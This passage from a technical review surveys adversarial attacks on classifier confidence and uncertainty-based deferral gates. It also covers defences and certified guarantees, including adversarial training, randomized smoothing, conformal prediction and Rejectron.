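where the attacker may use any change within the budget. To find the low end, they use the stabilizing attack. To find the high end, they minimise −(1/C) · Σ log p(c) over the C classes, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.5 nats, and an attacker can lower it to 0.2 or raise it to 1.1. The span is 0.9 nats, and if the gate's threshold is 0.6, the attacker can decide whether the gate accepts the image.

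The span covers many attacks, since they all raise or lower the uncertainty. ACE, for example, moves errors towards the low end and correct predictions towards the high end. However, the span doesn't show which class the network predicts at either end, so it can't measure a joint attack. A weak attack will also make the span look smaller than it is.

### Why adversarially trained networks are less confident

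Adversarial training should help against underconfidence attacks, because entropy is highest at the decision boundary and the training makes that boundary harder to reach. Overconfidence attacks move inputs away from the boundary, so any protection against them needs a different explanation. Ledda and colleagues look for one in a case with two classes and unlimited training data.

Suppose that a share z of all inputs identical to x belongs to class A. Ordinary training minimises the loss when the network gives A a probability of z. Now suppose that an attacker can shift the network's probability, a, by an amount b in either direction. The attacker always lowers the probability of the correct class, so the average loss becomes

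−z · log(a − b) − (1 − z) · log(1 − a − b)

and is lowest when

a = z − b(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the trained output is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy is 0.573 nats instead of 0.325. An attacker who wants to reach a given low entropy must therefore reduce it by a larger amount.

This protects a gate only if its threshold stays the same. A gate with a threshold of 0.45 nats would accept this input with the ordinary network and defer it with the robust one. To restore coverage, the operator has to raise the threshold above 0.573 nats, which also makes it easier for the attacker to push an input's uncertainty below it. The following illustration adds a more ambiguous input, with z = 0.6, and an attacker who can shift either network's probability by 0.2.

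| Training | Entropy of clear input (z = 0.9) | Entropy of ambiguous input (z = 0.6) | Ambiguous input after overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.325 | 0.673 | 0.500 |
| Adversarial | 0.573 | 0.686 | 0.551 |

With ordinary training, an entropy threshold of 0.4 still accepts the clear input and defers the attacked one. With adversarial training, no threshold can do this, because the attacked input has lower entropy than the clear one. The clear input also starts with higher entropy after adversarial training, which helps an underconfidence attack raise it to 0.690 nats, compared with only 0.611 after ordinary training.

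The protection must therefore come from a smaller b. The illustration uses the same b for both networks, even though an attacker can shift an ordinary network's probabilities much further than a robust network's. The derivation also treats b as fixed, although it depends on the weights, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training reduces b.

The argument doesn't extend to ensemble disagreement either. With unlimited data, every member would learn the same probabilities, leaving no disagreement to attack. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only two classes and assumes training reaches an ideal equilibrium.

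### Spans of 23 robust networks

Ledda and colleagues measured the spans of 23 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained networks by accuracy under attack. They attacked 8,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 150 steps of projected gradient descent. The budget was 8/255 for the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 4/255 for the 8 ImageNet networks.

The table shows selected results. The confidence gap is accuracy minus average confidence, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the network is underconfident.

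| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Mean span (nats) | Gap, no attack | Gap, overconfidence attack | Gap, underconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 39 | 29 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 27 | 19 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 9 | −6 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 15 | 4 | 33 |
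| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 16 | 2 | 24 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 6 | −20 | 20 |

The maximum entropy is 2.30 nats for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. The mean spans in the table therefore cover 15% to 40% of the possible range on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. Ledda and colleagues measured a smaller span, 0.149, on one other CIFAR-10 network, but they consider it unreliable because that network's design is known to mask its gradients.

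Networks that kept more accuracy under attack tended to have smaller spans, but the relationship was weak. The ResNet-18 in the first row ranked only 13th of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks for accuracy under attack but had the smallest reliable span. Its average confidence was only about 47% before any attack, so a gate requiring 80% confidence would have deferred at least four in ten ordinary images. Several of the most robust networks also had entropies spread between about 0.6 and 1.8 nats on ordinary images. An operator switching from an ordinary network to one of these would have to choose a new threshold, as in the two-class illustration.

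The mean can also hide the images that matter most to an attacker. On four of the CIFAR-10 networks, the underconfidence attack left some images at an entropy of about 0.1 nats and raised others to about 1.6. An attacker could fill a review queue with the high-entropy images.

Nearly all the networks were underconfident before the attacks, as the theory predicts, so average calibration is a misleading measure of the damage. On one CIFAR-10 network, the overconfidence attack reduced the confidence gap from 14 points to zero. The network therefore looked perfectly calibrated on average, even though the attack had lowered the uncertainty of its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

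Ledda and colleagues also tested outliers on six robust networks. They mixed 800 unfamiliar images with 8,000 from CIFAR-10, attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy, and measured how often a random outlier had higher entropy than a random CIFAR-10 image. For outliers from CIFAR-100 classes absent from the training data, the rate was 82% to 84% before the attack. At a budget of 8/255, it fell to between 64% and 68% on five networks and to 35%, worse than guessing, on the sixth. For handwritten digits, the rate was 60% to 94% before the attack and 54% to 91% after it. The network that did worst on the attacked CIFAR-100 images did best on the digits, so an operator can't rely on a test with one kind of outlier.

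Ledda and colleagues contrast these results with the reversed rankings they found in undefended models in 2023. The comparison favours adversarial training, but they did not test an undefended network under the new conditions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Some of the robust networks also recognised outliers poorly before any attack. A score of 60% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs of animals and vehicles, is only slightly better than guessing.

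### ACE against an adversarially trained network

In 2021, Galil and El-Yaniv reached almost the opposite conclusion, that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection against ACE. They compared two versions of EfficientNetB0 on ImageNet, one of them adversarially trained. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better), multiplied by 1,000, when the attacker knew the network's parameters.

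| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| 0.00005 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

Adversarial training halved the area at a budget of 0.0005 but gave no benefit at 0.005, where both networks were close to the worst areas their accuracies allow, 558 and 574. Deep ensembles similarly gave useful protection against ACE's smallest changes but little against changes of about one brightness level.

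Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that standard adversarial training concentrates on the relatively large changes needed to cause a very high loss or cross the decision boundary, whereas ACE makes smaller changes. They expect that training on ACE itself, or on a range of smaller perturbation budgets, might work better.

The choice of network probably explains much of the conflict with Ledda and colleagues. The EfficientNetB0 that Galil and El-Yaniv tested was trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial images to make a network better at recognising ordinary ones, whereas RobustBench networks are trained specifically to resist attacks. The attack budget can't explain the conflict, because Ledda and colleagues let the attacker change ImageNet images about three times as much as the largest budget in the table allows.

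The two studies also measured different things. ACE can succeed even when the span is moderate. If a correct prediction has an entropy of 0.8 nats and an incorrect one has 1.2, an attacker who can move each by 0.3 can reverse their order. The smallest mean span on ImageNet was 1.35 nats. Running ACE on the RobustBench networks and plotting the risk-coverage curves would show whether their spans are small enough to preserve the ranking. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* found that robustly trained models failed under strong attacks, which is a reason to doubt that the ranking would survive.

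### Training on attacks against confidence

Obadinma and colleagues developed calibration attack adversarial training, a defence close to what Galil and El-Yaniv had suggested. It replaces the usual adversarial images with images altered to raise or lower the network's confidence without changing its prediction. The network trains only on these images, so it learns from the small changes that standard adversarial training tends to miss.

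Their second defence, compression scaling, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its confidence afterwards. It assumes that a good classifier is usually right and confident, so low confidence probably results from an attack. It divides the confidence scale into equal bins and maps each bin to a higher, narrower range. For example, if the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 is mapped to the range from 0.80 to 0.88, a confidence of 0.45 becomes 0.82.

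Obadinma and colleagues compared compression scaling with other defences and recalibration methods. It performed best overall, but they found significant limitations in every approach. They judged the defences by calibration error, which overstates how well compression scaling protects a gate. If the bins stay in the same order, the cases do too, so a gate that accepts the most confident 80% accepts the same cases as before. If the operator instead keeps a fixed threshold of 0.8, the gate now accepts the case whose confidence rose from 0.45 to 0.82. This undoes the effect of an underconfidence attack, but it also lets through any genuinely doubtful case in the same bin.

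Stutz and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained the network to lose confidence under attack. They argue that standard adversarial training forces the network to be confident everywhere within the attack budget, but gives it no sensible rule for inputs just outside that budget. An attacker with a slightly larger budget, or a different measure of distance, can then find inputs on which the network is confidently wrong.

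Their confidence-calibrated adversarial training looks for the change that gives any wrong class the highest probability. It then trains the network towards a mixture of the correct answer and an even spread over the K classes:

target = λ · (correct class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ

where the size of the change ‖δ‖ is at most ε, and ρ controls how fast confidence should fall. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target for the correct class is 1 on the original image, 0.41 after a change of one tenth of the budget, and about 0.10, no better than guessing, after half the budget. Half of each batch consists of ordinary images, on which the network still learns to be confident.

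Stutz and colleagues then add a gate whose threshold rejects at most 1% of the ordinary images that the network classifies correctly. They tested this defence with seven attacks for each measure of distance, adapted to maximise confidence in a wrong class and run with up to 5,000 steps and 50 restarts. They report that it is more robust than standard adversarial training to larger changes and to kinds of change absent from training, and that it loses less accuracy on ordinary images.

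They give a simple example of why confidence-calibrated adversarial training reduces accuracy less than standard adversarial training. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, exactly ε apart, with different correct labels, and one makes up 30% of cases. Standard adversarial training trains the model to give each input's label confidently everywhere within ε of that input, which includes the other input. The model does best by giving both inputs the more common label, so it is wrong 30% of the time. The confidence-calibrated version requires confidence only at the inputs themselves, so the model can classify both correctly.

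The coverage loss of 1% applies only when there is no attack. Stutz and colleagues measure robustness on the images that the gate accepts, so an attacked image that the gate rejects counts as a success for the defence, even though it gives the operator's reviewers another case. Underconfidence attacks may also become easier, because the network is trained to lower its confidence after very small adversarial changes. This trade-off would suit a system in which an accepted error is much worse than a needless review, but not the hospital whose reviewers are already overloaded. Montreuil and colleagues' robust losses for learned deferral are instead meant to keep the decision the same under attack.

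### Training an ensemble to disagree when attacked

These methods all work on the confidence of a single network. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, trained an ensemble's disagreement instead. They used five networks with dropout and passed each image through every network ten times, then computed the mutual information U across the 50 predictions. Their attack takes one step that should lower the disagreement:

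x′ = x − ε · sign(∇U(x))

Training adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

5 · ( [U(x′) − U(x)] / log K − ε/ε_max )²

where K is the number of classes and ε_max, the largest budget, is 0.02. The penalty is zero when disagreement rises in proportion to the size of the change. With ten classes and half the largest budget, disagreement should rise by 1.15 nats, although the attack was designed to lower it. Training needs no examples of outliers.

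Everett and colleagues tested how well disagreement separates outliers from familiar images when the gate may flag at most 1% of the familiar ones. They chose this limit because people stop trusting a system that raises many false alarms. Their scores run on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the table, "label training" means standard adversarial training with a one-step attack, and "disagreement training" means their own method.

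| Familiar images | Outliers | Attack on outliers | Ordinary training | Label training | Disagreement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | None | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | One step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | None | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | One step | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | None | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
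| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | One step | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope, another object dataset | None | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope, another object dataset | One step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Standard adversarial training did not help disagreement under attack, beating ordinary training in only one of the ten attacked tests, some of which used random noise as the outliers. Zeng and colleagues' adversarially trained ensembles did better than plain ones in most tests, but their gate used confidence. We therefore can't assume that the protection Ledda and colleagues found for entropy extends to a gate that relies on disagreement. However, Everett and colleagues' label training was much weaker than the methods used to train the RobustBench networks.

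Disagreement training reduced classification accuracy by at most 2% in most experiments, but by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on the ImageNet classes. It also more than doubled computing time on both, because it adds an attack and the five networks have to train together. On the ImageNet classes, the largest task, the ensemble was still close to chance at detecting outliers that were real images.

The CIFAR-10 rows suggest a problem with the test. With disagreement training, the attack raised the score from 0.68 to 0.84, making the outliers easier to detect. The step that should have lowered disagreement evidently raised it, as the training intended, so the attacker could no longer rely on the gradient. An attacker could do better by leaving the images alone, and probably better still by taking many small steps. Everett and colleagues left multi-step attacks to future work. Until someone tries them,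 the high scores under attack may show only that the method defeats the one-step attack used in training.

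## What can be proved about deferral under attack

An experiment can show that one attack fails against a gate, but a better attack may still succeed. Better attacks broke most of the ensemble defences that researchers retested. A proof, by contrast, covers every change within the budget. The consistency guarantees for learned deferral concern only the average loss, so they don't cover every such change. For disagreement, a guarantee about each case can be proved in a few lines.

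### How far disagreement can fall

Suppose a gate measures the gap between two members' probabilities for the same class, and no allowed change to the input can move either probability by more than r. If the probabilities are p and q before the attack and p′ and q′ after it, then

|p′ − q′| ≥ |p − q| − |p′ − p| − |q′ − q| ≥ |p − q| − 2r

The attacker can shrink the gap most by moving the two probabilities towards each other, which reduces it by at most 2r. If the gap is 0.7 and r = 0.2, at least 0.3 remains, so a gate that defers when the gap exceeds 0.25 still defers. In a larger ensemble, the same bound applies to the two members whose probabilities are furthest apart.

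The gap can also grow by 2r, so an attacker might raise the gap between two members in perfect agreement from zero to 0.4, and the gate would defer. With these numbers, the bound can't rule out a needless deferral for any case. It could rule one out only if r were below 0.125, half the threshold.

The bound also doesn't help when the members agree from the start. If all of them give class A a probability of 0.6 and the attack moves them all to 0.4, the prediction changes but the gap stays at zero. With two classes, the prediction is safe only if the average starts more than r above 0.5, or above 0.7 in this example.

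A guaranteed gap between two ensemble members does not guarantee a high variance or mutual information, the usual scores for disagreement. If two of five members are 0.3 apart and the other three are halfway between them, the variance can be as low as 0.009 and the mutual information as low as 0.018 nats. A gate with a threshold of 0.1 nats would accept that case, so an operator who wants the guarantee should use the gap itself as the score.

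For an ordinary network, r is often close to 1, because changes of a few brightness levels can turn a confident A into a confident B. The guarantee is useful only for networks built to have a small r.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing limits r without any knowledge of how the network works. The procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and predicts the most common class. Two nearby images have largely the same noisy copies, so the vote changes slowly from one to the other. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, no change shorter than

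R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the prediction. Here Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and R limits the straight-line distance, not the change to each pixel. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

A vote discards the network's confidence, since a copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, averaged the probabilities instead. If the average is p, then after any change of length R it stays between

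Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

The largest possible shift is 2Φ(R/2σ) − 1, which is the r in the gap bound. It stays within 0.2 if R is at most about half of σ. Probabilities near 0 or 1 can shift less, so two members at 0.9 and 0.2 stay at least 0.42 apart when R is half of σ, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.3.

When σ = 0.5, half of σ is a distance of 0.25. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so a change of that size spread evenly moves each value by a sixth of a brightness level. ACE, the attack that reverses the confidence ranking, moves an image a distance of at most 0.19 with a budget of 0.0005 per value, and at most 1.9 with a budget of 0.005. The certificate would cover the smaller budget but not the larger one, which does far more damage.

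Kumar and colleagues improved on these limits by recording how the probabilities vary across the noisy copies. If every copy gives the top class a probability of 0.55, no change to the image can lower the average. A limit based only on the average must also cover a network that gives the class a probability of 1 on 55% of the copies and 0 on the rest, and a change of 0.13σ could lower that network's average to 0.5.

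They also found that the certified radius was barely related to confidence. Some ImageNet images had a large radius but a low probability for the top class, so a gate that accepted every prediction with a large radius would accept many low-confidence ones.

The averages are estimates, so the certificate must allow for sampling error. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which requires a margin of about 0.006. With 100 copies, the margin would be 0.19, almost as large as the r of 0.2 that the gate has to tolerate.

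The network being smoothed can itself be an ensemble. Averaging the members cancels some of their separate reactions to the noise, which is the idea behind *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021). If this raised the winning class's share of the votes from 0.90 to 0.95, the certified radius would grow from 0.64 to 0.82 at σ = 0.5. But the certificate covers only the ensemble's joint prediction. To certify the gap between members, an operator would have to smooth each one separately. With five members and 100,000 noisy copies of the input for each, that takes 500,000 network passes per case.

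### Certified calibration

An operator who sets a confidence threshold of 80% usually expects predictions at that confidence to be right about 80% of the time. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can easily make that expectation wrong. On ImageNet, changes of at most 2/255 raised a ResNet-50's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points without altering any predicted class. The most damaging attack on an adversarially trained version raised it from 9.0 to 13.5.

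They then worked out how bad calibration could get if smoothing had already certified each prediction and limited its confidence. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). The score is worst when every correct prediction is at its lower confidence limit and every wrong one is at its upper limit. A correct prediction whose confidence can fall to 0.8 then contributes 0.04, and a wrong one whose confidence can rise to 0.75 contributes about 0.56.

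The worst calibration error is harder to find because it depends on how predictions are grouped by confidence. Emde and colleagues searched for it with a numerical solver, which may miss the true maximum, so they call the result approximate. The Brier bound is exact for the given limits.

The table shows results for single smoothed networks on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly within the radius. The other columns, where lower is better, compare standard adversarial training with the better of two methods that train on attacks against calibration. Brier scores are multiplied by 100, and a model that always reported 50% confidence would score 25.

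| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst calibration error, standard | Worst calibration error, calibration training | Worst Brier score, standard | Worst Brier score, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 | 28.9 | 19.4 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 24.9 |

A radius of 0.5, spread over a CIFAR-10 image, is about two brightness levels per value. Even with the best certificate, confidence could be wrong by 41 points on average at that radius, so a threshold of 80% would be almost meaningless. Real attacks may do less harm than this worst case. Training on calibration attacks helped mainly at the larger radii, and it improved the ImageNet results by only 1–2%.

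### Why catching every attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an attacked input and classifying it correctly are closely linked tasks, though many researchers have assumed that detection is easier. A gate works at distance ε on an image x with correct label y if it accepts x with label y and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the label y or defers.

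From this gate one can build a classifier that never defers and resists attacks at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker turns x into x̂, at most ε/2 away. The classifier proceeds as follows:

1. Run the gate on x̂. If the gate accepts, use its label. This label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the gate defers, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the gate accepts, and use that input's label.

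The search always finds an input that the gate accepts, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the gate accepts it. It may find another input first, but that input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the gate must have labelled it y. The classifier is therefore right wherever the gate works, but it is too slow to use because nobody knows an efficient way to search every nearby image.

The converse builds a gate from a classifier that gives the label y everywhere within ε/2 of x. The gate runs the classifier on the input it receives and defers if any input within ε/2 gets a different label, so it accepts x. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the halfway point is within ε/2 of both x and the attacked input, and the classifier labels it y. The gate therefore defers unless the attacked input is also labeled y. However, the gate defers on or misclassifies every clean input on which the classifier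 is not robust.

Because of this link, one can check a detector's claimed robustness against what classifiers achieve at half the distance. One CIFAR-10 detector's published results implied 75% robust accuracy for changes of length 2.9. The slow classifier would then have 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 30%. He examined 14 detection methods, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Those 12 included Feinman and colleagues' detector and feature squeezing, both of which adaptive attacks had already broken.

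Such a result doesn't prove a claim false, because a slow classifier might in principle be better than any fast one. Tramèr doubts this, since the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. Results for certified methods, which a weak attack can't inflate, closely match the theory. On CIFAR-10, one classifier provably kept 39% accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector kept 37% at up to 8/255.

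The same check applies to a disagreement gate. Suppose its designers report that, for 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepts the clean version with the correct label and catches every harmful change up to 8/255. That claim implies a classifier with 95% accuracy at 4/255. The best result at that size in 2021 was about 79%. Networks have improved since, but the strongest one in Ledda and colleagues' selected results had 71.1% accuracy at 8/255, so a claim of much more than that for a gate at 16/255 warrants the same scepticism.

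The argument doesn't rule out gates that defer many clean cases, because Tramèr counts each such deferral as an error. If a gate accepts only 60% of clean images, its score can't exceed 60%, and it implies only a classifier that researchers can already build. Such a gate could catch every attack within its budget, provided the operator can pay people to handle the other 40%. At the extreme, a gate that defers everything never accepts a wrong answer. As in Stutz and colleagues' tests, deferring an attacked image counts as a success, so a gate can meet the definition even if the review queue is overloaded.

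### Conformal prediction under attack

In conformal prediction, the operator sets a threshold so that the prediction sets contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. With 1,000 labelled cases and a target of 90%, the operator looks up the probability the model assigned to the correct class in each case, and finds the highest threshold that at least 901 of these probabilities reach. The set for a new case contains every class whose probability reaches that threshold. This works for any model, although an inaccurate one produces large sets.

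A simple gate accepts a case if its prediction set contains exactly one class and defers otherwise. Even without an attack, this doesn't guarantee selective risk below 10%. If 600 of 1,000 sets contain one class, all 100 permitted misses could be among those 600, and selective risk would be 16.7%.

This guarantee fails under attack, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee for selective risk does, because it requires new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. If the threshold is 0.3 and the attacker lowers the correct class's score from 0.5 to 0.2, that class drops out of the set. If only a wrong class remains, the gate accepts it. The attacker can also enlarge the set to force a deferral, as Bao and colleagues did.

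*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) restores the guarantee for attacks up to a fixed radius. The method adds noise to the image many times and counts how often each class scores above a threshold. For example, the rule for clean images might include a class if it scores above the threshold in at least 60% of the noisy copies. By the smoothing formula, an attack of length σ/2 cannot lower 60% below 40%, so the robust rule includes every class that reaches 40%. The robust set therefore still contains the correct class whenever the clean set would have.

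Robust sets are larger as a result. If four classes pass on 75%, 50%, 45% and 10% of the copies, the clean set has one class and the robust set has three. A gate that accepts only single-class sets would now defer this case even though nobody attacked it.

Sampling error makes the sets larger still. The previous leading method produced much larger sets when it used fewer than 2,000 noisy copies per image, and at high coverage rates or radii it could return every class, which is no use to the operator. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski got small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies, partly because their method computes one certificate for the whole system instead of one for each case. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduced the number of copies to one. In its tests on CIFAR-10, ordinary conformal prediction failed to maintain its coverage under attack, while predictions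 on noisy images maintained it better, even before the correction for attacks.

### A cheaper certificate that may sometimes be wrong

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the same statistical approach to build something closer to an ordinary gate. The gate adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold λ. The method guarantees that, on average, the gate approves a prediction that an attack has changed for at most 5% of inputs.

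To choose λ, the operator runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred clean images, which don't need labels. Only images that fail the certificate can lead to false approvals, so λ must be high enough that the gate rarely approves them. Attacks can raise the approval rate, so the limit on clean images must be stricter than the limit under attack. With σ = 0.5, keeping the rate below 5% under attacks of length 0.25 requires keeping it below 1.6% on clean images. For attacks of length 0.75, the clean limit is 0.08%, and the formula needs about 1,200 images to certify a rate that low. Zargarbashi and colleagues used between 200 and 500, which probably explains why the table has no result at that radius.

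The table shows their ImageNet results for a ResNet-50. "Correct" is the share of all images that are both approved and correctly classified.

| Radius | Full certificate: approved | Full certificate: correct | Cheap gate: approved | Cheap gate: correct | Cheap gate: measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 60.0% | 72.9% | 56.8% | 4.17% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.29% |
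| 0.25 | 64.9% | 53.6% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 47.6% | 29.0% | 28.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 41.1% | No result | No result | No result |

The full certificate takes 2,000 network passes per image. The faster gate takes 51 passes, 50 of which determine the label. If the system runs the full certificate only when the faster gate does not approve an image, it averages 829 passes per image at a radius of 0.14 and approves 72% of images.

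Both methods certify that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. At a radius of 0.14, the full certificate approved 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% of all images were both approved and correctly classified, so a fifth of the approved predictions were wrong even without an attack. An operator who wants low selective risk needs a further check on accuracy.

The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. When the gate approves 56% of cases, false approvals could make up 8.9% of those approvals without violating the guarantee. Because the limit is an average, the false approval rate can be higher for rare classes, and an attacker who can choose which kinds of case to submit could focus on those. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses where some errors are acceptable, such as monitoring or deciding when to run the computationally intensive certificate.

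Another test used a language model that sorts news stories into four topics, with an attacker who inserts tokens. The gate that takes less compute approved 70.7% of stories when it had to withstand one insertion, but only 4.5% when it had to withstand five. The full certificate approved 89.3% for one insertion and 14.6% for five.

### When the attacker can submit anything

All these guarantees apply only to changes of limited size. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removes that limit. The attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any number of test cases with any inputs. The system sees the whole batch of unlabelled test cases before deciding which to defer.

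The rule for deferral must be chosen after seeing the batch, because an attacker who finds a single error that a fixed rule accepts can submit it thousands of times. In a test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues copied misclassified letters 3,000 times each, with one pixel slightly altered. SelectiveNet, whose rule is fixed, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and a reported 77% on the attacked batch. A simple model trained to tell the batch from the training data could reject most of the copies and few ordinary letters.

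Their main algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier h, then searches for another classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it as often as possible on the test batch. It defers every case on which the two differ, and repeats the search until the remaining disagreement is small. Schweighofer and colleagues' later search for disagreeing networks is similar, but it treats each input separately and has no such guarantee.

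The proof assumes that some classifier in the family being searched is always right, both in training and on the attacked cases. With n training cases and n test cases, the errors and the needless deferrals are then each at most

√( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. Errors are counted as a share of the whole batch, and needless deferrals as a share of the original cases before the attacker replaced any. The number d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. It measures how flexible the family is.

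For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 1%, both limits are 5.9%. The operator can lower one by raising the other. Allowing errors on 10% of the batch reduces the limit on needless deferrals to 3.5%, while allowing only 1% raises it to 35%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families no algorithm can improve on the general √(d/n) rate by more than a constant and logarithmic factors.

A limit of 5.9% permits 5,900 errors in a batch of 100,000, so the guarantee is more useful against spam than against a rare attack on one valuable case. It also doesn't protect reviewers from overload, because the algorithm may defer every case that the attacker altered, and the limit covers only the others.

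*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) gives a better rate by counting each deferral as a fixed loss α. If the attacker corrupts a share γ of the test cases, the total loss is at most γα plus a term roughly proportional to d/n. With 3% of cases corrupted and a deferral counted as a tenth of an error, γα is 0.003.

Most gates have to decide each case as it arrives, so they can't wait for a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work from 2010 and 2011 on this sequential setting, in which the system learns the right answer after each case. One result describes a trade-off between mistakes and deferrals, but even very simple tasks can be impossible. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for every number above an unknown cut-off, and the system has learned that 0 is "no" and 1 is "yes". An attacker can keep submitting numbers from the range that is still undecided.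 The system has to guess or defer on each one, and the attacker never runs out of them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running their method daily on the accumulated cases, which would catch some errors after the system had acted on them.

Large neural networks are far from meeting the conditions of the proof. Rejectron needs an exact search for the classifier with the fewest errors, and it may repeat that search up to 16 times per batch in the 5.9% example. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the best network. The proof also assumes that the family contains a perfect classifier. If the best one is wrong on 1% of cases, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and needless deferrals will both stay below about 3.5%. A network's VC dimension can easily exceed a million, and at d = 1,000,000 a 5% limit would require about 29 billion labelled training cases and a test batch of the same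 size.
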